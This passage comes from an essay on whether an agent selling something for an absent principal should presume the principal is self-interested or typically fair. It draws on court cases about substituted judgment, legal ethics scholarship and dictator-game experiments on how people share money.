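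Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, put Hinde's own needs first. If a large estate produced more than he needed, the court could do what Hinde would probably have done and support his relatives. Relatives had no right to the money merely because they were next of kin or would inherit it later. Eldon reasoned that a rich man would rather have his brothers and sisters properly maintained than have them "disgrace him as beggars".

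This became known as substituted judgment, because the court tries to make the decision that the person would have made. Croucher quotes the legal scholar Louise Harmon, who objected that Eldon apparently made no effort to find out what had been in Hinde's mind and instead imagined "a generic, reasonable lunatic" who was prone to giving money away. Writing in 1895, the American writers William Thompson and Richard Hale thought that Eldon had intended to use such a generic standard. They reported that courts would not hear evidence about how a miser or a spendthrift would have used the surplus. On their account, the doctrine was more a presumption of ordinary generosity than a default tailored to the individual, though Croucher notes that later chancellors did look for evidence of family closeness and of the person's earlier intentions.

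A court has much less to guess about when the person has left a plan. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re duPont* (1963), guardians proposed large gifts in trust to an incapacitated person's children and grandchildren. The gifts would save tax and also followed a plan the person had intended to carry out while still competent. The court applied substituted judgment to the gifts.

Two years before the miners' case, Megarry held in *Re D (J)* (1982) that a court making a will for a patient should consider the actual patient, including any strong antipathies, deep affections or vigorous religious and political views. He still required the patient to be "acting reasonably", so a court did not have to reproduce every grudge. His approach to pensions looks much less personal, but thousands of pension savers have to share an investment policy, whereas a judge can write a will for a single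 patient.

In *Re C*, decided about ten years later, the court had almost no evidence of what Miss C herself would have wanted. She was 75, had lived in care since she was ten and had inherited £1.6 million. Mr Justice Hoffmann presumed that she would have been "a normal decent person", because one should assume this of anybody unless there is evidence to the contrary. Such a person would have recognised that the money came from her family and that the public had paid for her care, and the will reflected both. It also left £10,000 to a volunteer who was one of the few people to have taken an interest in her.

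Hoffmann's presumption falls between the typical-person default and the most-ethical default, since he asked what a decent person would do by the moral standards of the day. But it is hard to tell from a will how much anyone would sacrifice. Miss C could not keep the money after her death, so the court only had to choose who would receive it. A gift made during life leaves the giver with less, which is why Eldon allowed gifts only from the surplus.

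Some Australian courts have been much less willing to presume what a decent person would do. Olive Fletcher had Alzheimer's disease and a will that divided her estate equally between her two children. Her son had owed his parents $63,555, but his bankruptcy would wipe out the debt. The man who managed her affairs asked the Supreme Court of Victoria for a new will to restore equality, which would have given the son roughly $98,000 of the $259,000 estate and the daughter $161,000. The judge refused, saying it was not his place to impose an intention that he thought she might or ought to have. In *Boulton v Sanders* (2004), the Victorian Court of Appeal refused to approve a will for a 90-year-old woman who had often changed her mind, because the proposed will was no more likely to match her wishes than several others.

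These courts could decline to guess because, unlike the agent selling the bicycle, they had another default to fall back on. If a judge makes no new will, the old one applies or, if there is none, the rules of intestacy divide the estate.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 changed English law by requiring courts to decide according to the person's best interests, considering their past and present wishes, their beliefs and values, and the other factors they would probably have weighed. In *G (TJ)*, Morgan (2010) held that payments to an adult daughter could be in the best interests of her mother, Mrs G, even though Mrs G would never know about them. The Act lets courts make gifts and wills for the benefit of others, and he thought it unlikely that Parliament meant to allow only gifts that would please or profit the giver. He therefore concluded that a person's "interests" could include acting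 altruistically. He approved the payments once he was satisfied that Mrs G would not need the money during her lifetime.

Another judge, Mr Justice Lewison, had suggested that many people have an interest in their family remembering them with affection for having done the right thing. The case summary *Re G(TJ)* records that Morgan did not think this relevant, because the court, not the person, makes the gift, and relatives who lose a dispute are unlikely to think that the right thing was done. Denzil Lush, for years the senior judge of the Court of Protection, would prefer a return to the older method of standing in the testator's shoes. In *Statutory wills*, he describes it as more realistic and more respectful than what he experienced under the later law.

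The most useful distinction for an agent facing silence comes from a 2014 judgment by District Judge Eldergill, quoted at length in 39 Essex Chambers' *Re Peter Jones*. He would let a court presume decent intentions when a person has left a matter undecided, but not use that presumption to overrule a decision the person has made. If someone has just made a will that leaves out a relative they dislike, and then has a stroke, a court should not ordinarily put the relative back in. Incapacity, he wrote, "is not an opportunity for moral correction". But many people never get round to making a will. In those cases, unless there is evidence to the contrary, a judge may assume that most people want to do the right thing by their family and loved ones.

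### Is the law cautious about principals or about agents?

All these rules put evidence about the particular person or group first, except the old practice that Thompson and Hale described. When that evidence is lacking, attorneys and pension trustees must look mainly to the principal's material interest, but English judges acting for an incapacitated person have been willing to presume some generosity towards family and carers, as long as the person's own needs are met.

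The Mental Capacity Act holds attorneys and courts to the same best-interests standard, but it lets attorneys make only limited gifts, mostly customary presents of a reasonable size, while a court can give away large capital sums. This difference must come from a belief about who is deciding rather than what the principal wants, since the same principal could come under either rule. An attorney may be the person receiving the gift, or may hope to receive one later, while a judge gets nothing.

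*Ferrara* supports this explanation, since the court described the best-interest requirement as a way to prevent abuse. If that is the main reason for the rule, it is weak evidence that principals are self-interested, because a precaution against abuse can make sense even when most people are honest.

Fear of self-enrichment explains only part of this caution, though. The yearly limit in section 217 applies to gifts to anybody, including people in whom the agent has no interest, and the Uniform Act has a separate rule against some agents making gifts to themselves. Courts also have better information than attorneys. In Mrs G's case, a lawyer took the judge through her finances and the Official Solicitor represented her separately. Some of the caution also protects old and ill people from running out of money, which would make sense even if every attorney were honest and every principal generous.

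In *Cowan v Scargill*, Megarry objected to the union's trustees using other people's pensions to pursue a policy they believed in. Nobody needed to show that they would profit personally. The same concern applies to an honest agent, especially one with firm views about fairness. An agent that sells the bicycle for £150 because it thinks equal division is right gains nothing from the discount, but it gives up £50 that its principal might have gained.

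How much of the law's caution should apply to the bicycle sale therefore depends on the agent. If the agent has no connection with the buyer and can't profit from a low price, one of the main reasons for presuming material interest disappears. But the agent might still substitute its own values for the principal's, and the principal would still have difficulty finding out what the buyer would have paid. Requiring the agent to record the buyer's offers and explain any discount would reduce both problems without presuming that the principal is selfish.

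The more generous cases do not help the buyer much, however. The relatives, carers and volunteers in them had some claim on the person's affection or gratitude, which a stranger answering an advertisement does not have, and the money usually came from a surplus. The closest authority for a sale to a stranger is *Buttle v Saunders*, where the trustees had to go back and explore the higher offer.

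## Should an agent presume that its principal is self-interested?

The self-interest default can be sound even if most people are fairly generous. Similarly, the court in *Buttle v Saunders* didn't need to find that the beneficiaries were selfish. Defenders of the default can argue that the agent's job is to serve one person, that the other side can look after itself, and that a principal can correct a grasping agent's mistakes more easily than a generous agent's. Lawyers have argued over such claims since the 1970s, often using examples of clients who never said how much they minded hurting others.

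### Loyalty to a client nobody asked

On the traditional view, which legal ethicists call the standard conception of the lawyer's role, a lawyer pursues the client's aims as far as the law allows and is not morally answerable for them. The American law professor Katherine Kruse, in *Lawyers, Justice, and the Challenge of Moral Pluralism*, calls supporters of this view traditionalists. They want lawyers to give the public morally neutral access to the law, while their opponents would permit or require lawyers to turn some clients away on grounds of justice or morality.

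Taken literally, the standard conception does not support any presumption about fairness, because a client's aims could be generous. But Kruse (2010), in *Beyond Cardboard Clients in Legal Ethics*, objects that legal ethicists rely on "cardboard clients", who care only about their legal and financial interests. In one stock example, a client owes a debt, but his creditor has waited too long to sue. The lawyer faces a dilemma only if the client would rather keep the money than pay.

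In *Engaged Client-Centered Representation and the Moral Foundations of the Lawyer-Client Relationship*, Kruse (2011) thinks practising lawyers are prone to a similar mistake. Their training teaches them to sort a person's problem into claims, defences and evidence, and they can end up valuing the client's legal rights more than the client does. Similarly, a broker who spends all day on prices could overestimate how much the seller of a bicycle cares about the price.

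Her main example is *Spaulding v Zimmerman*, a Minnesota case. *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions* (Cramton and Knowles, 1998) reconstructs it from the court record and interviews. In August 1956, two cars collided, killing two people. John Zimmerman, aged 19, was driving one of them, and his passenger David Spaulding, aged 20, was badly hurt. Spaulding worked for the Zimmermans' road construction business. His father sued on his behalf. About a week before the trial, a doctor working for the defence reported that Spaulding had an aneurysm of the aorta, which might rupture and kill him.

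Spaulding's own doctors had missed his aneurysm. The defence lawyers kept quiet about it, and he settled for $6,500. He lived with the aneurysm for nearly two years before his family doctor found it during an examination for the military reserve and arranged surgery.

The lawyers never told Zimmerman about the aneurysm or asked him whether to disclose it. Kruse thinks he would probably have agreed to tell Spaulding, who was a neighbour and a workmate, especially as Zimmerman's brother had died in the crash. That is plausible but still a guess. It is also unclear how much Zimmerman gained from the silence. Cramton and Knowles conclude that apparently nobody was seeking more than the insurance would cover, so the insurers would have paid most of a larger settlement. Zimmerman's insurer had also chosen his lawyer.

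A loyal lawyer can't sacrifice Zimmerman's interests to Spaulding's out of pity, but also can't treat the insurer's interests as Zimmerman's. As in the bicycle sale, the duty of loyalty isn't enough to establish what the principal wants.

### Can the other side look after itself?

Defenders of hard bargaining often argue that nobody has to weigh both sides' interests, because the seller's agent looks after the seller and the buyer or the buyer's agent looks after the buyer. If the two bargain equally well, the bicycle may sell for around £150 even though neither is aiming at a fair price. But if only the seller has a skilled agent, the price will probably be closer to £200, so presuming self-interest does the most harm to the buyers who are least able to bargain.

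Some principals may care less about people who have other options. Molnár and Heintz, in *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, describe a 20-person pilot study based on the dictator game, in which the person dividing the money knew that the recipient could reject the division and take a guaranteed sum instead. Dividers chose the selfish option in the vast majority of cases, even when another option would have produced more money in total. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that an agent selling a bicycle has more reason to presume its principal is self-interested when the buyer is a dealer with ten other bicycles to look at than when the buyer is a student who needs this one by Monday.

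Spaulding's lawyer was at the start of his career and faced an experienced trial lawyer, but even a much better lawyer might not have asked about an injury that three doctors had missed. Division of labour works badly when only one side has the crucial information, and it doesn't work at all for someone who has no part in the deal, like the neighbour below the drummer's flat. Wendel (2000) describes even lawyers as having a duty to avoid inflicting unjustified harm on third parties, as well as a duty to advance their clients' causes.

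### What a principal can check

It is easier to check whether an agent got a high price than whether it acted fairly. In *The Jurisprudential Turn in Legal Ethics*, Kruse raises the related worry that lawyers interpret the law for their clients in private, without the public scrutiny that judges face. She objects to theories that leave lawyers too much room for judgment. A lawyer who quietly softens a client's demands out of decency is exercising this kind of judgment.

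But an agent that presumes self-interest still has to use judgment. Kruse discusses an example by the legal scholar Stephen Pepper, in which regulations forbid a factory to discharge more than 0.050 grams of ammonia per litre, but the regulator ignores violations below 0.075. A lawyer who presumes that the factory's owner wants as much as the law allows must decide whether to mention the higher figure. Lawyers who disagree about this could all say that they were following the self-interest default, and the people who drink the water would bear the consequences.

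A principal who looks only at the financial result may also approve of something they would have hated if they had known about it. If Zimmerman had judged his lawyer only by the settlement, he might have thought the lawyer did well to settle a claim for a crushed chest, broken collarbones and concussion for $6,500.

The checking argument still has some force for ordinary sales, because a principal who has said nothing about fairness has set no fairer price to check the agent against.

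### Giving the money back

An agent selling a bicycle has good reason to presume that the seller is self-interested, because the seller can return an extra £50 they didn't want but can't reclaim £50 the agent gave away by mistake. The strength of that reason depends on how bad each error would be and how often people would actually correct it.

It also depends on the principal finding out that there was a choice. Zimmerman could not have corrected a decision he never heard about. An agent can usually avoid this problem by reporting what the buyer was willing to pay and what else the agent could have done. But if software sells a hundred things a year for someone who never opens its reports, its first price for each will nearly always stand.

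Some harms can't be repaired even if the principal learns of them at once. If Spaulding's aorta had ruptured, Zimmerman could have paid the family but not undone the death. A refund is also no use to a buyer who walked away from a hard bargain and bought another bicycle. The reversal argument applies to money the principal received from someone they can still find, and is much weaker otherwise.

### Whose generosity is it?

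An agent that gives away £50 of the seller's money does not make the seller generous. On one view, generosity has moral worth only if the giver chooses it, so the agent should hand the seller the full £200 and let the seller decide whether to give any away.

This argument is weaker than it seems. The buyer is £50 better off whether or not the seller deserves credit, just as Spaulding needed the diagnosis more than he needed Zimmerman to be virtuous. The seller also chose neither to be generous nor to press a student for the last £50. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, Kruse describes autonomy as being the author of one's own life, and a hard bargain the seller didn't want can interfere with that as much as a gift the seller didn't want. Respect for autonomy is therefore mainly a reason for the agent to ask the seller. When the agent can't ask, the remaining case for taking £200 is the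 reversal argument, that the seller can still give some of it away later.

### Asking about values, and guessing at them

Kruse's alternative to the cardboard client grew out of the teaching of practical legal skills in the mid-1970s. In early versions, lawyers were supposed to stay neutral and avoid even giving advice, on the assumption that clients already knew what they wanted. Kruse favours a more active approach. The lawyer asks what matters to the client, listens, and checks whether a stated wish fits the client's other commitments, because people often discover what they value only when they have to choose. She does not want lawyers to try to make their clients better people. She says clients may ask a lawyer for moral advice, as they might ask a dentist or a plumber, but they came for legal expertise.

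An agent whose principal is on a flight can't have that conversation. Kruse considers a similar problem with young children, people with dementia and corporations, whose values a lawyer can't easily discover by asking. She thinks lawyers are tempted to pursue such a client's wealth and power, which she calls "a safe default choice" when the lawyer doesn't know of any competing values. They are also tempted to assume that the client shares their own values. She would rather have the lawyer look for evidence, such as the decisions an old person has made over a lifetime or a company's mission and reputation. This is a tailored default, and it is good advice where such evidence exists, but a broker who met the seller this morning may have almost none.

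Lawyers who impose their own values can harm their clients, a danger that is easy to underestimate if one imagines a kind lawyer and a greedy client. Kruse asks readers to imagine a lesbian couple planning to have a child in a state where the law doesn't let them marry or adopt jointly. Their lawyer believes that homosexuality is immoral and that the child will suffer. If the lawyer acts on what any decent person would supposedly want, the couple could be greatly harmed. Securing the strongest legal position for them would at least be useful.

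Money has a similar advantage, because people with very different values can all use it. The seller can spend the extra £50 on a holiday, give it to a church or return it to the buyer. This usefulness seems a better argument for the self-interest default than loyalty or autonomy, since it does not depend on the principal being selfish. But it assumes that the principal doesn't mind how the agent got the money, and Zimmerman might have minded very much.

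### Do people overestimate self-interest?

People seem to overestimate how self-interested others are. That is a reason to doubt the simpler defense many people would give of the default, which is that most principals are out for themselves. Miller and Ratner (1998) asked students whether they would give blood and what they thought their peers would do. According to the newsletter Experimental History, 63% said they would give blood for nothing and 73% said they would do it for $15, a difference that was not statistically significant. They guessed that 32% of their peers would give blood for nothing and 62% would do it for $15. They therefore expected the money to make a difference of 30 percentage points among their peers, three times the 10-point difference in their own answers.

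In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) preregistered and ran replications of two of the original studies, with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment on giving blood, by 0.59 standard deviations in the American sample and 0.57 in the British one. They also overestimated how much being a smoker determines someone's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with a stronger communal orientation, a measure of concern for others' needs, were no more accurate. Choosing a caring agent may therefore not remove the error.

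These studies compare guesses about other people with what people say about themselves, and people don't always do what they say. Experimental History notes that only about 3% of people donate blood. Medical Xpress (2013) reports on a field study of nearly 100,000 donors at 72 American Red Cross blood drives in Ohio. Among people who had given before, advertising a $5 gift card raised the likelihood of giving by 26%, and a $10 card by 52%. In Miller and Ratner's study, the students' answers about themselves imply that $15 would raise giving by about 16%, while their guesses about peers imply a rise of about 94%. The field results fall between these figures. The populations and payments differ too much for an exact comparison, but money may well influence people more than they admit and less than others suppose.

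*Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) describes experiments by Epley and Dunning in which people predicted their peers' moral choices fairly accurately but overestimated their own generosity. Epley and Dunning suggested that people may judge others' self-interest correctly when the sacrifice is immediate and overestimate it when the sacrifice is remote. A seller deciding whether to give up £50 faces an immediate sacrifice, so the case against presuming self-interest is weaker there than the blood donation studies alone suggest. Because people overestimate their own generosity, a principal asked directly about fairness could also give too flattering an answer.

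Molnár and Heintz avoided some of these problems by having people bet on others' choices. In their main experiment, with 117 participants, one person chose between two divisions, such as 600 units for themselves and 300 for the recipient, or 500 and 700. The recipient could accept the unseen choice or take a guaranteed amount, and this time the first person didn't know about the guarantee. If a recipient who is indifferent to risk accepts the unseen choice until the guarantee reaches 360, they must think there is a 15% chance of getting 700, since 0.15 × 700 + 0.85 × 300 = 360.

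Participants' bets implied that they underestimated how often others would choose generously, and their answers when asked directly were even more cynical. They also tended to predict that others would choose as they did themselves, so an agent that would take the £200 may be too quick to assume that its principal would too.

This evidence is a reason to be less confident that principals are selfish, but it doesn't show that most of them would want £150. People can overestimate how selfish others are and still be right that most would take the full price.

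### When many agents make the same presumption

Dale Miller (2001) also thinks that the belief in self-interest helps to confirm itself. In *The norm of self-interest*, he proposes that Western cultures have a norm according to which self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive, so people act and speak as though they care more about material gain than they do. Ylikoski explains that people who give unselfish reasons often meet with suspicion, so they give selfish ones instead. A seller who wants a student to get a fair deal may tell the broker "I just want it out of the shed", which gives the broker one more reason to think that sellers do not care about buyers.

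Experience may not correct the belief that other people are self-interested. In a trust game, one person can hand money to another, who may return a share or keep it all. Ylikoski reports that 80% to 90% of recipients typically honour the trust, but that the people deciding whether to trust them expect only 45% to 60% to. Someone who trusts and loses money learns from it, but a person who wrongly refuses to trust never finds out what would have happened. Similarly, an agent that always gets £200 will hear from few of the principals who would have been content with less.

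Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three in five sellers want £200 and two in five want £150. If every agent presumes self-interest and only a quarter of the fairer sellers object, 90% of the bicycles will sell for £200. Anyone who studies the prices will conclude that nine in ten sellers are selfish, and may design the next agent accordingly. The presumption will seem well supported, even though the sellers are no more selfish than before.

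People's motives may also change. In *Crowding Out Morality*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz (2012) describes an experiment in which Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness almost doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Schwartz thinks the fine led parents to see lateness as something they could pay for rather than a breach of an obligation, though he acknowledges that they may simply have learnt that the penalty was smaller than they had feared. He also discusses a Swiss survey in which 51% of respondents would accept a nuclear waste dump in their community, but only 25% of those offered about six weeks' pay a year would do so. If every agent treats a sale as a contest over money, sellers and buyers might likewise stop thinking that fairness applies to it.

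That remains a conjecture about agents, and the wider theory also calls for caution. *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* argues that objective reality and human nature limit how far a false theory can make itself true. The evidence from economics students is mixed too. *Economics Education and Greed* reports that students who had taken several economics courses kept more money in dictator games, and that a short statement on the benefits of self-interest made greed seem more morally acceptable. But Ylikoski points out that the wider research leaves it unclear how much economics makes students selfish and how much it attracts selfish students.

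Any widely shared default would distort the evidence to some extent. If every agent in the example aimed for £150 and a quarter of the sellers who wanted more objected, 85% of the bicycles would sell for £150 and sellers would look much fairer than they are. But the two kinds of seller may not be equally willing to object. If Miller is right, sellers would correct a generous default more often than a selfish one, because asking for more needs no explanation, while asking for less invites suspicion. The delegation experiments by Hamman and colleagues suggest a pressure in the other direction, since some people would rather not ask for the selfish outcome themselves.

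## Should an agent presume the fairness of a typical person?

If people overestimate how selfish others are, an agent could instead presume that its principal is about as fair as people really are. Mr Justice Hoffmann similarly presumed that Miss C would have been a normal decent person. Unlike him, an agent that follows the typical-person default has to decide what such a person would charge for a bicycle, so it needs evidence about how people divide money.

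### How much do people give away?

Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides alone how to split money with a stranger. The stranger can't retaliate and usually never learns who the dictator was, so a selfish dictator has no reason to give anything.

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of 131 papers. Dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, and 64% gave something, so those who gave anything gave about 44% on average. Engel's overall average is higher than the 20% that Fehr and Charness describe as typical, perhaps because he included variations that make people more generous, such as games with especially deserving recipients.

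Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, checked Engel's data against the original papers and corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages. Most of his results held. They also found that researchers had used the name "dictator game" for three different procedures. In the standard one, half of the participants decide how much to give and the other half only receive. In an interactive version, everybody does both and ends up with what they kept plus what somebody else gave them. In a third version, everybody decides but the experimenters carry out only half of the decisions. When a pound given was worth a pound to the recipient, people gave about 5 percentage points less in the interactive version than in the standard one.

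How much dictators give also depends on their other options. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and found that dictators give significantly less when they could also take money from the recipient, an effect Engel had missed. The corrected estimate by Grech and colleagues also shows less giving, but the difference is not statistically significant. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) instead studied games where the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Across 39 experiments, recipients ended up with 35.5% of the money when dictators took and 27.5% when they gave.

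One can describe the bicycle sale as taking or as giving. Each pound added to a starting price of £100 takes from the buyer, while each pound off a starting price of £200 is a gift to the buyer. Flage's averages would put the price at £164.50 under the first description and £172.50 under the second, although the seller and buyer are dividing the same £100 in both cases.

### Who counts as selfish?

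A single gift is little evidence of what the giver would do if giving were cheaper. Experimenters therefore have the same person make many choices at different prices, then estimate the two weights in the formula introduced earlier: β, the weight on the other person's gain when one is ahead, and α, the weight when one is behind. Both are zero for a selfish person. An altruist has at least one positive weight and no negative one. An inequality-averse person dislikes both having less than another person and having more, and so has a positive β and a negative α. Such a person would pay to help someone who has less and to reduce what someone with more has. Envious or spiteful people have at least one negative weight and no positive one.

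The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer designed a test that separates these types by repeatedly asking people to choose between an equal division of money and an unequal one. For example, a participant might choose between £10 each and a division that gives them £11 and the other person £5. The next choice might raise the £11 to £12. The point at which the participant abandons the equal division shows how much they would give up for it. Other researchers used an algorithm to group people who made similar choices, without setting the number of groups in advance. It found three groups in each of three large samples.

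The table shows the lowest and highest shares of each type that Fehr and Charness report.

| Type | Students, Kerschbamer's test | General public, Kerschbamer's test | General public, groups found by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% | 15–33% |
| Inequality averse | 7–12% | 23–68% | 37–51% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% | 30–34% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% | no separate group |

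People count as unselfish in Kerschbamer's test even if they put only a small positive weight on someone else's gain, so the result doesn't show that at least two thirds of sellers would want less than £200 for the bicycle. In an experiment by Charness and Rabin, half of the students gave up 25 units of their own so that another person would get 350 more. This was kind, but they gave up only a fourteenth of what the other person gained. Lowering the price of the bicycle costs the seller a full pound for every pound the buyer gains, and many people who would make the students' sacrifice would not do that.

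### The average principal is not the average person

Under the formula, a seller whose β is below one half wants the full £200. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 144 experimental estimates of β and found an average of 0.331. Someone with that β would pay up to 49 cents to give another person a dollar. Fehr and Charness, using an updated version of the same analysis, report an average of 0.387 in dictator experiments, which they consider the cleanest measure. Someone with that β would pay up to 63 cents, still less than a dollar. An agent that assumes an average principal with a β of 0.387 will therefore conclude that its principal wants the full £200, even though the average dictator gives away 28%.

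The two findings are compatible because, in this model, gifts don't rise smoothly with β. A person with a β of 0.49 gives nothing, while a person with a β of 0.51 gives half. When Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published their model of inequality aversion in 1999, they assumed that 30% of people had a β of 0, 30% had 0.25 and 40% had 0.6, figures they chose to fit earlier bargaining experiments. The average β is 0.315, and a principal with that β wants £200. But 40% of these people want £150 and 60% want £200, as in the invented population described earlier, so the average price they want is £180.

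Engel's dictators give the agent even more answers to choose from. Their average gift corresponds to a price of £172, and their most common choice, giving nothing, corresponds to £200. The median dictator gave something, so the median price is below £200. The agent has some reason to treat any of these three prices as what a typical person wants.

The simple formula also fits many individuals badly. Nunnari and Pozzi point out that it predicts gifts of nothing or half, whereas people usually choose something in between. Sellers who want £170 may therefore be less rare than the formula implies. Cappelen and colleagues, whose work Fehr and Charness describe, used a formula that allows for them. If *X* is the total to divide, *s* is the share a person considers fair for themselves and *y* is the amount they keep, they value the outcome at

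*y* − γ(*y* − *sX*)² / 2*X*.

The number γ measures how strongly unfairness bothers a person. Because the difference is squared, each pound beyond the fair share is more uncomfortable than the last. The person therefore keeps *sX* + *X*/γ, or everything if that is more than *X*. A seller who thinks half of the £100 is fair and has a γ of 5 keeps £50 + £20 = £70, so they want a price of £170.

Averaging preferences first is misleading here too, but it now makes the principal look too generous, whereas with the simpler formula it made the principal look too selfish. Suppose one seller has a γ of 2.5 and wants £190, while another has a γ of 10 and wants £160. Their average price is £175, but a seller with their average γ of 6.25 would want £166. An agent should therefore work out what price each kind of person would want before it summarises anything.

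### Typical of whom?

Students were the participants in 33 of the 42 studies that Nunnari and Pozzi examined, but most people who need an agent are not students.

Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, gave the same 12 decisions to 815 people representative of the Swiss public and to 65 students in Zurich. Each decision offered seven ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In some decisions, participants could pay to increase the partner's payoff, and in others they could pay to reduce it. An algorithm classed 50.8% of the public as inequality averse, 34.4% as altruistic and 14.8% as selfish. It classed 54.5% of the students as selfish and 41% as altruistic, and found no inequality-averse group among them.

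The difference could change the price of the bicycle. Inequality-averse and altruistic participants both tended to choose equal payoffs when they could pay to help. If everyone in those two groups also split the gain on a bicycle equally, 85% of Swiss adults would want £150, compared with 41% of the students. The median adult would want £150 and the median student £200.

The true share of adults is probably below 85%, because not everyone in these groups chose equality every time. The equal division was always the middle of the seven options, which may have attracted some people. But the students saw the same options, so its position can't easily explain why they differed. Although 65 students is a small sample, Epper and colleagues found the same gap in inequality aversion in nine other datasets.

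Nunnari and Pozzi, however, found no difference in average β between students and other people. They had few studies of non-students, and those used various methods. The Swiss comparison is better evidence on this point because both groups faced the same decisions.

Fairness also varies by country. On Kerschbamer's test, about 65% of Germans were inequality averse, compared with 23% of Danes. Nunnari and Pozzi's estimates imply an average β of about 0.48 in southern Europe and 0.28 in northern Europe and the United States, though only six of their studies came from southern Europe. *Social preferences across different populations* describes research in which people made higher offers in places with more exposure to markets.

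An agent that knows its principal's age and sex knows only a little more about her fairness than one that knows nothing about her. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) collected data on 15,016 individual decisions and found that women give about 4 percentage points more than men, which is £4 on the bicycle. In the Swiss sample, older people had a noticeably higher β, but age, income, education and sex together explained less than 8% of the variation. A 70-year-old woman might also object to getting a lower price because of her age and sex. What she charged for the last thing she sold is probably better evidence, and using it is less likely to offend her.

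The most relevant group for an agent is probably its own principals. A broker who works for bicycle dealers should not presume that they behave like the Swiss public, and people who choose a broker known for hard bargaining presumably want it. But researchers are less likely to have studied narrower groups.

### From a gift to a sale

Dictators usually divide a windfall, unlike the seller of the bicycle, and this difference seems to matter a lot. In the corrected data of Grech and colleagues, dictators who had earned the money gave about 17 percentage points less, and dictators gave 13 points more when the recipient had earned it. Taking 17 points off Engel's average leaves a gift of 11%, or a price of £189. This calculation is crude, but it shows how much one detail can change the answer.

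But people who have earned more do not always claim everything they have earned. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment with Austrian army recruits in which two people produced a joint payoff and one of them divided it. Those who had done 62.5% of the work asked for 54.5% of the money on average. Early studies of this kind, including this one, often misled participants about their partner or their own performance, but later experiments without deception also found that people respect earnings.

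It is hard to say how much of the £100 gain a seller has earned. Someone who spent three weekends restoring the bicycle has a better claim to the gain than someone who found it in the shed, but both were lucky to meet a buyer who wants it so much. People disagree about how far luck and effort should affect a fair share, so they would not give one typical answer even if the sale were described to them perfectly.

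Prices in busy markets are poor evidence of what people want. Fehr and Charness explain why with a game in which someone offers two people 3% of a sum, and the offer stands if either accepts. A person who hates unequal divisions but expects the other to accept can't prevent an unequal division by refusing, so they may as well accept too. Similarly, a fair-minded buyer bidding against nine others may offer close to £200, because at £150 somebody else would get the bicycle. An agent that judged people by such prices would think them more selfish than they are.

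Even without rivals, people seem less generous when the outcome depends on what both sides do. In such experiments, the average β in Fehr and Charness's figures is only 0.214, perhaps because participants see each other as opponents. Someone with that β would pay 27p to give another person £1. Haggling is this kind of situation, so the lower β seems to favour the higher price. But the agent in the example knows that the buyer will agree to £200, so it has no bargaining left to do, and its choice looks more like a dictator's.

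The size of the sum is less of a problem. Fehr and Charness cite experiments in which people still showed concern for others when as much as $10,000 was at stake.

The evidence is more useful for small favours than for prices. A person with a β of 0.387 will give up £1 if somebody else gains more than £1.58, and even a person with a β of 0.214 will do so if the gain is more than £3.67. Suppose the parties have agreed a price, but the buyer's train is late. Waiting 20 minutes would cost the seller £2 worth of trouble and save the buyer £15. On either figure, the agent should presume that the seller would wait, even if the agent has just charged the buyer £200.

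### A first guess that evidence can change

The typical-person default has an advantage over both alternatives because the agent can treat it as a first guess and revise it. Suppose that 60% of sellers want £200 and 40% want £150. This seller asks for "a sensible price", and the agent has found that sellers who want £150 are twice as likely to use that phrase. Out of every 100 sellers, if 18 of the 60 who want £200 use it, then 24 of the 40 who want £150 do. Of these 42 sellers, 24 want £150, so the agent should now think it 57% likely that this seller does too, and change its best guess from £200 to £150.

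An agent that starts from data on what other people choose is also less likely to assume that its principal shares its tastes, provided that somebody else picked the data.

But typical preferences are not always attractive. In dictator experiments, the average α is −0.266. A person with that weight would refuse any deal that gave the other side more than about 4.8 times their own gain. Suppose the bicycle is worth £400 to a buyer who has only £120. At that price the seller gains £20 and the buyer £280, so a seller with the average α would refuse. Many real sellers would accept, since in another of Charness and Rabin's experiments 69% of students let someone else have more when it cost them nothing. But some would refuse out of envy, and few people would want an agent to presume that they are envious. If an agent copied people's generosity but not their envy, it would be using a moral standard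 to decide which typical preferences count.

### Should a minority pay for the majority's fairness?

Suppose 70 out of 100 sellers want £150 and 30 want £200. An agent that presumes they all want £150 is right about most of them, but the other 30 lose £50 each because of what the majority wants. People don't usually accept this reasoning. If 70 households in a street give £50 to a hospice, the collector can't take £50 from the other 30 on the grounds that most people there are generous.

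A defender of the default can reply that the agent takes nothing the 30 sellers already had. Each of them still gets £50 more than they would have accepted. Presuming self-interest also treats some people as if they were like the others, since 70 sellers would then charge more than they wanted and their buyers would pay £3,500 more in total.

This reply shows that a wrong guess harms someone under either default, but not that the two harms are equivalent. The agent agreed to act for each seller, not for sellers on average, and it made no such promise to the buyers. The Law Commission's test for pension trustees allows some members to bear a cost for an ethical view they may not share, but only if it poses no risk of significant financial detriment to the fund. Trustees also have the excuse that all the members share one fund, whereas an agent selling bicycles can treat each seller separately.

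The objection is therefore strong when the agent would give up half of a £100 gain, but weak when it would wait 20 minutes for a train. It is also weaker if the agent has told the seller beforehand, in words they are likely to read, that it will split the gain unless they object, because the seller has then at least had a chance to keep the £50.

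## Do people want those who act for them to be as fair as they are?

Dictator games show how people divide money when they make the decision themselves. A seller who would take £50 off for a student in person may still want their broker to charge the full £200, and may have hired the broker for that reason. Another seller may haggle harder in person than they would tell someone else to. An agent therefore needs to know how people's wishes change when someone else divides the money, and experiments have found both kinds of change.

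### Handing over the blame

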